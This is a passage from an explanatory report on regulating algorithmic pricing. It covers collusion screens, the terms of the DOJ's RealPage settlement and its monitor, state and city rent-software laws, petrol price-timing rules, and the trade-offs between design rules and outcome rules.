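The screens lost accuracy abroad because honest bidding differs between countries. Japanese firms have more information about the estimated cost of a contract, so their bids are closer together, and an honest Japanese tender can resemble a rigged Swiss one. Measuring each tender against its own country's average corrected much of the problem. This supports Gal's concern about the test environment, since a standard learned in one market can give wrong results in another even when it works very well in the first.

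An overall accuracy rate conceals the balance between hits and false alarms. In the models tested abroad, accuracy on rigged tenders differed from accuracy on honest ones by as much as 20%. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 tenders, of which 100 are rigged:

| Rigged tenders caught | Honest tenders cleared | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 45 |
| 85% | 85% | 85 | 135 |
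| 75% | 95% | 75 | 45 |
| 95% | 75% | 95 | 225 |

Even the screen that is right 85% of the time produces more false alarms than hits, because honest tenders are much more common than rigged ones. That is acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but a flag would be a poor basis for a fine or for refusing to approve a pricing agent.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority released a free screening tool to public buyers in 2017. The tool drew on just over 100 tenders and nearly 500 bids. The country had no central store of procurement data, and buyers who improved their own copy of the tool had no way to share the improvements. The authority withdrew it in January 2020. Denmark's competition authority developed a similar tool with Spain, Sweden and others, and considers access to data its biggest obstacle.

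Pricing agents would be harder to screen than bidders. Nazzini and Henderson explain that a model of this type needs examples of both collusion and competition, preferably from the same market. Court cases supply examples of cartels, but tacit collusion is generally lawful, so courts rarely have reason to identify it. The available price data are also often too coarse. A Greek government platform collects daily prices for more than 60,000 products sold online, but a daily snapshot could miss most of the price changes made by an agent that reprices every few minutes.

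A screen may still work after some attempts to evade it. In Alberta's wholesale electricity market, the market monitor suspected in 2013 that firms were marking their anonymous offers so that rivals could tell whose they were. A later analysis found that machine learning could identify the firm behind an offer with 86% accuracy on average. After the monitor published its concerns, firms appeared to randomise the decimals in their prices, and the accuracy fell. Within three months it had recovered to 82%, even though the firms had removed the obvious pattern.

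### Bad targets and bad enforcement

Most of the problems in New York had little to do with what the audits examined. The city could require employers to state whether they use a covered tool, raise the fines, and have the agency assign auditors. Britain's screening tool needed a shared database. Such measures would help any audit, including one of a pricing agent's logs. An outside monitor, as in the RealPage case, can also keep a firm from controlling its own inspection.

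Volkswagen had a strong incentive to cheat, and its software could detect when a car was being tested. Higher penalties would weaken the incentive, and measuring pollution on the road would make detecting the test useless. A regulator of pricing agents could likewise compare an agent's test results with its logs from the market and investigate any unexplained difference.

Better enforcement would not fix the other problems with testing the learned strategy. An inspector with the full code, unlimited computing time and an honest firm would still clear two bandit agents that overcharge without punishing anyone. The inspector would also have to choose a rival and a cost before calling a price cut retaliation. Both problems arise because the test defines the offence as retaliation, even though buyers lose money from the high price whether or not a threat keeps it high.

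A forced price cut is therefore a weak basis for licensing agents but a useful tool in an investigation. Once prices in a real market look suspicious, the investigator knows who the rivals are and has records that show costs and demand much better than a forecast could. The agents have also finished learning, so the investigator can run saved copies of them against each other and has to guess at far fewer of the answers to Gal's questions.

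## Design rules already in force for pricing software

A regulator that restricts the inputs to an agent doesn't have to decide which of the agent's responses count as retaliation. The American government took this approach with RealPage, the rent-software supplier, in a settlement filed in November 2025. The settlement limits the data the software may use and changes several of its features, but leaves landlords free to charge any rent.

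It is the closest real case of regulating an agent's design parameters. But each seller in the pricing experiments had its own agent, whereas competing landlords all gave their data to RealPage and took recommendations from the same software.

### The case against RealPage

RealPage's software recommends a daily rent for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments in a building. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, two of the company's three products drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported.

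The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that these companies had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and to use software they knew would align their rents. Both claims concern agreements, so the government did not have to argue that tacit collusion is illegal. RealPage paid the department no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025).

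Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement. The judgment lasts seven years, though the Justice Department can end it after four. RealPage had 180 days from an earlier court order to make most of the changes. The parties filed that order on 24 November 2025, so the deadline was 23 May 2026 at the earliest.

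### Twelve months, sixteen months and a state

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has separate rules for runtime operation, when a finished model produces a recommendation, and model training, when RealPage builds or adjusts the model from data. The runtime rule is the stricter of the two:

| Setting | Limit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Data at runtime | No nonpublic data from other owners, with two exceptions | Each landlord should decide from its own data and public data |
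| Age of other owners' data in training | At least 12 months, and not from an active lease | 12 months is the most common lease length |
| Database copies in training | Free of active leases if at least 16 months old | Only about 7% of leases run longer than 12 months |
| Geographic detail in three existing models | No finer than a state | States tend to be larger than the local markets in the case |
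| Geographic detail in any other model | The whole country | Prevents new regional or local models |

The age limit and the ban on active leases overlap, but both are needed. A 12-month lease that began on 1 January 2025 had ended by February 2026, when its record was 13 months old, so RealPage could use it. A 15-month lease that began the same day was still running in February, so RealPage could not use it until April. RealPage can avoid checking each lease by training on a copy of its database that is at least 16 months old. A few very long leases will still be active when RealPage uses their data, which the department accepted because such leases are rare.

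Even old data on other owners' rents may be used to train only one of the three models. That model predicts, after the landlord has approved a renewal offer, whether the tenant will renew, so it needs the offered rent as an input. The other two predict whether a prospective tenant will apply and, before there is a renewal offer, whether a tenant will renew.

A year's delay is far too short to prevent punishment, according to the calculation for the two-seller market. The geographic limit matters more, because a landlord can't learn from a model that identifies only state-wide effects that the building across the street cut its rent last spring.

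The state limit is looser in some places than in others. The judgment's definition of "States" includes the District of Columbia, one city in a much larger metropolitan area. If that definition governs the word "statewide", a model could isolate effects in an area smaller than the local rental market, which the limit was meant to prevent.

RealPage must also retrain any model that used data the new rules forbid. This closes a loophole in ordinary memory limits, because deleting data does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The model keeps a compressed record of the data, just as an agent's value estimates do.

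### Buildings with little history

The software normally needs two years of a building's own records to estimate how demand responds to rent. A new building has none, and a large owner could fill the gap from its other buildings while a small one could not. The judgment therefore lets RealPage borrow another owner's confidential data, subject to four conditions:

- the building's owner has no comparable data from another property;
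- the borrowed data come from a different metropolitan area;
- RealPage does not use the same data for competing owners in one area;
- the borrowing stops once the building has two years of its own data.

For a first-time owner in Raleigh, RealPage could use records from a building in Phoenix but not from one elsewhere in Raleigh. If a competing owner opened another building in Raleigh, RealPage would need a different source for it. RealPage also can't give competing owners in one area the same artificial demand curve, which it constructs without any confidential data. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that shared data or curves would be a way to align rents, while a complete ban would have shut out smaller and newer owners.

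The second runtime exception covers surveys in which RealPage or landlords collected competitors' figures by phone or email. RealPage may make limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024 to keep parts of the software working, but it may not conduct new ones to set rents.

### Raising and lowering rents

Several terms concern features a developer wrote deliberately. The complaint alleged that RealPage used competitors' rents to set a range for each floor plan, and that the software could recommend a rent above the range but never one below it.

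Suppose the range for an apartment is $1,800 to $2,200. If the software may go 5% above the ceiling, it can recommend up to $2,310. The judgment requires RealPage to let the landlord set a matching allowance below the floor, which would permit recommendations down to $1,710. The wording doesn't require landlords to set this allowance, so a landlord that prefers the hard floor might be able to keep it.

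A separate limit on how far the recommended rent can move from one day to the next must now be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord chooses the percentage. If the software could raise its recommendation by 5% a day but lower it by only 1%, it would match a 5% rise in the market overnight but take about five days to match a 5% fall. The U.S. Department of Justice says symmetry stops RealPage from favouring increases over decreases.

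Other terms make it easier for a landlord to depart from the recommendation. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommended rents or obstruct them from overriding those rents. A landlord that wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must set the conditions itself. RealPage also may not artificially lower the number of apartments the software aims to lease, because a lower target can push up the recommended rent.

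These are all design rules, and some are easy to check. An inspector can confirm that two percentages match without predicting how a model will behave. But landlords who all accept symmetrical recommendations could still end up with high rents.

### What the monitor can inspect

A monitor paid by RealPage will check the company's compliance for three years, starting when the monitor's work plan becomes final. The department selects the monitor, subject to the court's approval, and can extend the term by up to 18 months.

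The monitor can obtain the software's code and pseudocode, a plain-language description of the steps the program takes. RealPage must also hand over documents that show how it trains its models, how the software determines rents, and whether it uses confidential data. The monitor can interview employees and hire technical consultants at RealPage's expense. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance.

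Code inspection is more useful here than in a search for collusive strategies, because the monitor only has to find out which data reached a neural network and how old they were, not what the network has learned. The monitor can get this information from training records even when it can't be recovered from the model's weights.

The arrangement also avoids some weaknesses of New York City's hiring audits, since RealPage neither chooses the monitor nor decides what evidence the monitor sees. But the public will learn less, because the monitor's annual reports go to the department, which can't share them outside the executive branch except in court or where the law requires it.

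If the monitor serves three years of a seven-year judgment, up to four years could pass without a monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice keeps the right to inspect the code for all seven years. RealPage's top lawyer must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The company has also agreed that the department need only show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

### What RealPage's software can still see

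The software may still use public data, including competitors' advertised rents, as well as information that a landlord gives to anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter. In the pricing experiments, agents needed only a rival's current price to learn to punish undercutting, so learning software used by two landlords could do the same under these terms.

The judgment does keep unadvertised discounts from competitors' software. A landlord might list an apartment at $2,000 a month and privately offer a free month on a 12-month lease, which lowers the average rent to $1,833, but a competitor's software would have only the $2,000 figure. Secret discounts make undercutting harder to detect and therefore to punish, so the rule could increase competition even though advertised rents remain visible.

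The runtime rule also appears to have a gap. It forbids the use of other owners' confidential data, but the definition excludes data that a landlord enters itself. The rule therefore doesn't seem to stop the software from using a competitor's confidential rents for the landlord who typed them in, although RealPage may not pass such entries on to other owners or train models on them. One of RealPage's products relies on manual entry, and the department acknowledges that landlords have entered confidential information into it before. Landlords who exchanged such figures would still risk a lawsuit.

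The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours strong competition enforcement, submitted a commentary questioning whether the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from acting as an "algorithmic cartel manager". The government received eight public comments in all and replied that it still supported the settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

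The judgment does not require anyone to measure rents. However, it lets the department reopen the case within five years if the department decides the terms have not fixed the harm, and the court could then order further terms. Rent data would be an obvious way to support such a request, so the effect on rents could still lead to further design rules.

It is too early to say whether rents have fallen. RealPage's deadline passed at most about six months ago, and many tenants are still on 12-month leases they signed before then. Any comparison would also have to separate the settlement's effect from that of the lawsuits, which had already given landlords a reason to change how they set rents.

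### Rules for the landlords

The government has negotiated similar terms with the landlords it sued, and some of those terms are stricter than RealPage's. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge, filed in July, the company's in-house software may not use outside landlords' confidential data of any age, whether at runtime or in training. The software also may not pool rents or occupancy figures from Willow Bridge properties that have different owners.

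Nearly the same restrictions apply if Willow Bridge buys software from a supplier, except that it may use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment, including one trained on other landlords' year-old data. Willow Bridge can therefore choose the looser standard. Once the RealPage judgment is in force, Willow Bridge can use RealPage's software without a certificate, but other suppliers must certify that their products comply.

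Pinnacle, another large manager, agreed in September 2026 not to use a supplier's algorithm trained on other landlords' data. It must accept a monitor if it uses a RealPage product, or another supplier's product that the supplier has not certified as compliant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). A supplier's certificate is much weaker evidence than a monitor's inspection, because the supplier wants to make the sale.

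The different terms suggest that 12 months is a negotiated compromise for this industry, not a general threshold for safe data. The department says the right limits depend on the facts of each industry. For example, a year-old apartment lease has usually ended, but an online shop's prices may be out of date within an hour.

Both landlords also promised not to agree with competitors to use a particular rent-setting product. Harrington studied this kind of agreement in his work on shared pricing software. An investigator could check rents for the price patterns he identified, but many landlords might choose the same product without any agreement, because it works well.

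The landlords' settlement terms partly close the gap in RealPage's runtime rule. Willow Bridge may not solicit or use competitors' confidential data to set rents, whether the data come from software, a phone call or a shared spreadsheet. But these terms bind only the landlords that have settled, and RealPage has many other clients.

### Compensation for renters

Renters sued separately for money. American antitrust law lets people harmed by a violation recover three times their losses, and the government's settlement does not affect their claims. They brought class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). A federal court in Tennessee approved the resulting settlements in October 2026. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage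 Class Deals* describes the settling defendants as dozens of corporate landlords.

Damages are closer to an outcome rule, because they depend on how much renters lost and don't prescribe how the software must work. But to win damages at trial, the renters would have had to prove an illegal agreement, not just high rents. A landlord that reached the same rents by watching competitors' advertisements would probably have owed nothing.

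The $360 million shows that private lawsuits can impose a substantial cost on firms without anyone first writing technical rules for the software. It doesn't measure the harm, because firms settle partly to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. A settlement can be well below the loss or, if the case is weak, above what a court would have awarded.

States have pursued their own claims. In June 2026, a judge approved an agreement by LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). WSOC-TV reported that Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had also settled with several states for $7 million and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents. The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M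 Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

The states have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that its federal settlement left them with nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The dispute also affects the federal case, because RealPage has to help the Justice Department against the remaining landlords only after it settles with the states. A judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's separate case against RealPage, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

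### State laws, city bans and court rulings

A settlement binds only the firms that sign it. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that apply more widely, but they regulate software in different ways.

California's AB 325, which covers every industry, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. That definition describes a design, but using or supplying such an algorithm breaks the law only if the user or supplier also takes part in an illegal agreement or coerces somebody into adopting the recommended price. Two sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high would therefore escape liability. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants.

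New York's law covers only residential rents and is much closer to a pure design rule. It applies to software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations breaks the law, even if the rent is low. Training an algorithm on the information counts as analysis, and old data isn't exempt. Software that satisfies the RealPage judgment could therefore still be illegal in New York.

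San Francisco and Philadelphia banned certain rent-setting software in 2024. San Francisco's ban applies to software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, so it resembles the runtime rule in the RealPage judgment. A city can adopt such a ban without estimating a competitive rent, but it may have trouble inspecting a national supplier's software.

Courts, by contrast, usually ask whether the firms agreed. That was the issue in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the casino-hotel case that the Third Circuit revived in July 2026. The ruling may still influence software design, even though it set no rules for how hotels must build or configure their software. If judges treat a pool of rivals' confidential data as a sign of agreement, as Holland & Knight expects, suppliers have a good reason to keep each client's data separate even where no statute requires it.

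European competition law regulates prices more directly through Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, including by imposing unfair selling prices. It can apply to several firms that are dominant together. This is an outcome rule, since it applies however the firms' software works, but an authority must first prove dominance and then decide which price is unfair. Two small sellers with collusive agents would be unlikely to count as dominant.

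### Limits on how often petrol prices may rise

Some governments restrict when prices can change instead of what data can be used to set them. Since 2011, Austrian petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. Germany's 2026 fuel package takes the same approach. Western Australia's FuelWatch goes further by requiring each station to keep its price unchanged for a whole day. These rules apply whether a person or software sets the price.

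Noon rules share features of design rules and outcome rules. Like an outcome rule, a noon rule restricts observed behaviour and does not regulate how a station chooses its price. In practice, though, it works like a limit on an agent's available actions, and a station can break it while charging a competitive price.

The effect on collusion could go either way. Suppose the two sellers set prices 24 times a day, starting at noon, and follow the one-round punishment. One of them undercuts the other at noon. Without the rule, both charge 8 in the next round and then return to 10. With the rule, they are stuck at 8 until the next noon:

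| | Undercutter's profit that day | Profit from staying at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices can rise at any time | 60 + 30 + 22 × 50 = 1,190 | 1,200 |
| Prices can rise only at noon | 60 + 23 × 30 = 750 | 1,200 |

The rule lengthens a brief punishment to a full day, which makes undercutting much less attractive. But if a seller does undercut, buyers get low prices for the whole day.

Collusion breaks down if both sellers go back to 10 every noon, whatever happened the day before. A seller can then undercut in the last round before noon and earn an extra 10 without being punished. If each expects the other to do that, neither loses anything by undercutting one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round that day.

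Field evidence doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Most research links FuelWatch to higher prices, but the scheme also prevents a station from responding to a rival's price cut until the next day. It is therefore a poor guide to the Austrian and German rules, which let stations undercut each other and respond to cuts all afternoon.

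## Costs to innovation and to consumers

Critics often say that restricting software hinders innovation more than penalising harmful results does, because design rules forbid useful techniques and quickly become outdated, while outcome rules let firms choose how to comply. New York's law, for example, makes some rent software unusable, whereas a noon rule lets petrol stations use any pricing software. The strength of each argument depends heavily on the particular rule.

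### What a seller learns from its rivals' prices

A ban on using rivals' prices would affect many firms. Gal cites a 2017 European Commission report in which 67% of firms that tracked their competitors daily used algorithms to do so, and 35% of those also repriced automatically. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues that pricing algorithms improve the allocation of goods and intensify price competition. It attributes any harm to the markets where firms use them and considers bans misguided.

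Gal argues that competing sellers also need the information in rivals' prices. Suppose a hotel learns that a concert will fill the town and raises its rate from 100 to 150. A second hotel that sees the increase can raise its own rate too. If its agent can't see rivals' rates, the second hotel learns of the extra demand only when its rooms start selling unusually fast. By then it may have sold most of them at 100, leaving few for later guests who would have paid more.

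Rivals' prices also guide investment. Suppose a firm could develop a better product for 1 million and expects to sell 100,000 units. It must charge 10 more than the cost of making each unit to recover its investment, and whether buyers will pay that depends on what the alternatives cost. Gal argues that a firm forced to disregard rivals' prices would be "partially blindfolded" and less certain of a return. It might also stay out of a market if it knew it could not respond to competitors' prices after entering.

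This argument is weaker against a rule that covers only a pricing agent's inputs. People usually decide whether to develop a product or enter a market, and the rule would still let them look up rivals' prices. MacKay and Weinstein would also let firms adjust their algorithms' settings based on past prices, and would forbid only automatic responses to rivals' prices. They doubt that online retailers, which sell so many products, could evade the ban by having employees copy rivals' prices. A small hotel could easily do so, which means the ban would be only a slight burden on it and would achieve little there.

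MacKay and Weinstein accept that the ban could raise some prices. For example, a seller may use rivals' prices to estimate the cost of after-sale service, and a cautious seller without that information might charge extra. Neither side can say how large such losses would be. Gal notes that economists have yet to study the long-term effects on efficiency and investment.

### Fast software and slow rivals

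Brown and MacKay's research suggests that consumers would gain from limits on automatic responses. Their model covers products that are similar but not identical, so a seller with a higher price keeps some of its customers. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

84 − 3 × its own price + 2 × its rival's price

If both set prices at the same time, each charges 21. Now suppose one of them buys software that resets its price whenever the other's changes. Its most profitable response is to charge 14 plus a third of the slower seller's price. The slower seller anticipates this and raises its own price, because its rival will follow part of the way:

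| | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both price at the same time | 21 | 21 | 1,323 | 1,323 | 126 |
| One seller responds automatically | 24 | 22 | 1,344 | 1,452 | 122 |

Both sellers earn more and buyers pay more, even though neither seller punishes the other. The slower seller has no reason to buy faster software, because prices would fall back to 21 if both were equally fast. MacKay and Weinstein therefore dispute the claim that limits on speed would discourage innovation, because firms that lag behind often profit from doing so.

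The example also shows why it is hard to regulate the weight an algorithm gives to a rival's price. The faster seller uses a weight of one third. If it used a weight of one, copying the slower seller's price exactly, the slower seller would charge 42, which is the monopoly price. An inspector who read either instruction would see only that the seller follows its rival, and would need to know demand to tell how harmful that was. A ban on giving a rival's price any weight avoids that calculation but removes the information Gal wants sellers to have.

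MacKay and Weinstein report what Brown and MacKay found when they applied the model to real prices. The data contained more than 3.5 million hourly observations from April 2018 to October 2019, covering seven brands of allergy drugs at five online retailers. The fastest retailer repriced about a third of its products each day, roughly twice each. The two slowest made almost all their changes on Sundays. Brown and MacKay estimated demand, then simulated the prices the retailers would have charged with equally fast technology. Compared with that simulation, unequal technology had these effects:

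| | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Average price | up more than 5% |
| Units sold | down about 1% |
| Consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) | down 4.1% |
| Retailers' total profit | up 9.6% |
| Fastest retailer's profit | up 22% |

If the effects were similar for all personal-care products, online buyers would lose about $300 million a year. Most of that money would go to the retailers, since sales barely fall. A regulator that protects buyers would therefore have reason to intervene, but one concerned only with total output would have little.

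These figures come from a simulation, because no regulator had equalised the retailers' technology. The simulation assumes that retailers would find the competitive price without responding automatically to each other. MacKay and Weinstein acknowledge that finding it takes detailed knowledge of demand and rivals' costs, which firms don't always have. The figures are good evidence that fast software can harm buyers, but weaker evidence of how much a ban would help them.

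MacKay and Weinstein call pricing software of this kind an "extractive innovation", a technical advance that moves money from consumers to firms. They compare limits on it to speed limits, which reduce the incentive to build faster cars but make roads safer. The comparison does not fit all pricing software, as they acknowledge. An algorithm may show a firm that it has mistakenly been charging less than the competitive price, and personalised prices can make a product affordable to more people.

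MacKay and Weinstein reject price controls as too disruptive. For most markets, they would rather limit how often firms may change prices than ban pricing algorithms from using rivals' prices. A regulator can check the timing of price changes without reading any code, whereas the ban would probably require a new agency to review algorithms. They suspect that one change a day would be enough for many consumer products. Ride-hailing firms could publish a daily schedule with higher fares for rush hour, though they could not respond to an unexpected surge in demand. MacKay and Weinstein also recognise that having firms change prices at the same time could make collusion easier.

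### Rents and empty apartments

Rental housing provides some evidence of both the benefits and the harm of pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) recorded which management companies adopted such software and studied their buildings' rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Managers with the software followed the market more closely, charging less in downturns and more in recoveries. An earlier version of the paper also reported that during recoveries, markets where more buildings used the software had higher rents and lower occupancy.

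Empty apartments and high rents could be a sign of coordination, since a cartel raises prices by selling less, but they could also mean that landlords had become better at judging when to wait. A landlord who signs a one-year lease today gives up the chance of a tenant who would pay more next month. PYMNTS, drawing on research by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, calls the value of that chance the option value of spare capacity. Software that predicts demand accurately might therefore advise a landlord to leave an apartment empty for a while, even without coordination.

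To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand and tested which assumption about landlords' behaviour best fitted the data. The best fit was a model in which landlords using the same software maximised their joint profit. They estimate that this coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year. That figure excludes the benefits of setting rents that respond better to demand, so it is not an estimate of what renters would save if nobody used the software.

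The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimated only the effect of coordination. It estimated that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings used a RealPage algorithm. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains that the calculation of the coordination effect started from two figures in Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work. Demand for a building's apartments falls by 4.79% if that building alone raises its rent by 1%, but by only 1.93% if every building does, because renters then have fewer cheaper alternatives. The economists assumed that the fall in demand for coordinating buildings lay between these figures, depending on how many apartments used the software.

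In the textbook formula, a seller earns most when its margin, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the percentage fall in demand caused by a 1% price increase. A building acting alone would set a margin of 1/4.79, or 21% of the rent. If a quarter of apartments used the software, the same increase would reduce demand by about 4.08%, and the margin would be about 25%. If costs stayed the same, a rent of $1,000 would rise to about $1,050.

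That illustration assumes other buildings have room for the renters who leave. When those buildings are nearly full, a building loses few renters to them even without coordination, so coordination adds little to its profit. PYMNTS offers this as a reason why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is fairly small. The Council of Economic Advisers also acknowledges that its figures don't vary with the level of rents or with how landlords who don't use the software respond.

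Landlords who share information could also charge different rents while still competing. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate this "information effect" from the "collusion effect". A ban on pooling confidential data would keep most of the software's benefit if the software responds well to demand because it analyses each landlord's own records, but would sacrifice some of that benefit to prevent coordination if the pooled data improve its forecasts. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, so they can't show whether most of the benefit was kept or some was lost after the RealPage settlement.

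### How quickly a rule becomes outdated

Some design rules would become outdated. A cap on learning rates has no effect on a language model with fixed weights, and a list of approved models would need revision every few months. Gal adds that firms may hesitate to invest in an algorithm if a change in the market could later make it illegal.

A rule about data can last much longer. A ban on using competitors' confidential data applies equally to a table of estimates, a neural network and a language model. Austria's noon rule dates from 2011, well before learning software reached German petrol stations. A price limit is an outcome rule, but it can become outdated within weeks if costs rise.

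Kaplow analysed a related choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He uses "rule" for a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and "standard" for one whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule in this sense, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Both design rules and outcome rules can take either form:

| | Content settled in advance | Content settled afterwards |
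|---|---|---|
| Restricts design | No confidential data from competitors | No unreasonably risky pricing software |
| Restricts outcome | No petrol price above a stated amount | No price unreasonably far above cost |

Kaplow mainly argues that the choice between a rule and a standard should depend on how often people will need to apply the law. A rule costs more to write because its details are worked out in advance, but each firm, lawyer and judge then spends less on interpreting it. Suppose a regulator spends $20 million finding out which data landlords can safely share, and the resulting rule saves each firm $40,000 in legal costs. The savings exceed the regulator's spending once more than 500 firms have used the rule. If new technology makes the rule useless after 300 firms have used it, a standard would have been cheaper.

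By this reasoning, rent software is a good candidate for a detailed design rule, because many landlords use the same few products for the same purpose. RealPage alone has more than 80% of the market, according to Calder-Wang and Kim. But whether a price is too high depends on costs and demand in each market, so a regulator that set permitted prices in advance would have to repeat the work constantly. That question is better left to a court or agency, provided the case is serious enough to justify the cost.

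### What outcome rules cost

Under an outcome rule, a firm can use any software that produces a lawful result, but that freedom is less useful if the firm can't tell which results are lawful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably, and courts have disagreed about whether to condemn shared rent software outright or weigh its effects (*Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law*, 2026). The court in the renters' case against RealPage chose to weigh the effects, partly because landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly and had not left every decision to the algorithm. A law against high prices would add disputes about what the competitive price is.

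Vague design rules have the same problem. Writing for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that fragmented and vague rent-algorithm laws leave software suppliers and their customers unsure how to avoid penalties. The complaint has some merit, since software that satisfies the federal settlement with RealPage may still be illegal in New York. But Terziev and Gulker also say that an algorithm's effect on consumers depends on its data and goals, which is a reason to write one clear rule about data rather than an equally vague rule about prices.

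Uncertainty can deter firms from using harmless software. Suppose a program would save a seller $3,000 a month but create a 5% chance each month that the seller is wrongly fined $100,000 for high prices caused by rising demand. The expected fine is $5,000 a month, so the seller does better without the program. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Balancing Efficiency and Consumer Welfare* (Marty and Warin, 2025) discusses a proposal that could increase this risk. In markets with few sellers and heavy use of algorithms, authorities could presume coordination if prices stayed high together and costs did not explain it. The firms would then have to prove that their algorithms were independent. Marty and Warin warn that strict intervention could discourage useful pricing tools, and note that many people favour concentrating on the markets most prone to collusion.

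Compliance costs may fall hardest on small firms. A $50,000 review takes 10% of a $500,000 profit but only 0.1% of a $50 million profit. Gal reports a similar argument that algorithms should not be restricted at all, because small firms may depend more on the savings from automated pricing. She thinks this argument cannot be settled in the abstract.

For small firms, a design rule can be cheaper to follow than an outcome rule. A supplier can build the required limits into its software once and sell it to thousands of shops. Under an outcome rule, each shop would have to know whether the recommended price was competitive, which a small shop can rarely work out. A legislature could exempt small firms, but the exemption could miss high prices set by two small sellers in a local market.

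Regret audits add the cost of keeping logs and trying random prices, and in slow markets they need far more data than a seller can produce. Some of this experimentation would happen anyway. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* proves that a learning algorithm must randomise to guarantee good results in every possible environment. A rival that can predict a seller's next price can make that price the wrong choice every time. For a seller that already randomises to avoid this, the audit adds only the cost of record-keeping and any extra experiments.

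### Changing the market instead of the agent

A government could avoid many of these costs by making undercutting more profitable without changing the agents. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) tested this idea in *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, using Q-learning agents on a simulated online marketplace. When a seller cut its price, the platform rewarded that seller by showing it to more customers. Gal explains that the reward can continue into later periods even if rivals then charge less, which makes it harder for rivals to punish the price cut.

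In the two-seller market, a seller that undercuts earns 60 in the first round and 30 in the second, when its rival punishes it. The total is 90, compared with 100 for keeping its price at 10. If the platform shows only the undercutter in the second round, the rival can still drop its price to 8, but no customer sees it. The undercutter again sells 20 units at 8 and earns 60, for a total of 120, so the threat of punishment no longer deters undercutting.

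The longer a rival would punish a seller for undercutting it, the longer the platform must reward that seller. If the rival threatens to charge 8 forever and the discount factor is 0.9, the platform would have to show only the undercutter for ten more rounds. Customers would have less choice meanwhile, which could harm those who prefer the other product. Johnson and colleagues found that platforms could also increase their profits by promoting competition, so some might do it voluntarily. Gal suggests a government could also require it, but the remedy works only where a platform controls what buyers see.

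Buyers can change the market themselves by using software that shops for them. Gal proposes that such programs combine many small purchases into large, infrequent orders. Suppose one program buys for all the customers in the two-seller market and orders eleven rounds' worth of goods at once from the cheaper seller. A seller that wins the whole order at a price of 8 earns 660, compared with 550 from sharing it at 10. Its rival can't retaliate until the next order, eleven rounds later. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a threat of permanent low prices would no longer deter undercutting.

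A buying program could also negotiate a private discount. Other sellers would not see it and might blame their lost sales on weak demand. Or the program could refuse to buy above a certain price. Sellers could still use any pricing software and any data.

The main obstacle is that many websites block automated visitors. Gal thinks regulators may therefore have to limit such blocking or require sellers to disclose prices in a standard format. Large buying groups could also gain enough power to push prices so low that suppliers leave the market. The big digital platforms are developing their own shopping assistants, and a platform that earns money from sellers may not want its assistant to bargain hard for buyers.

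## Harms other than high prices

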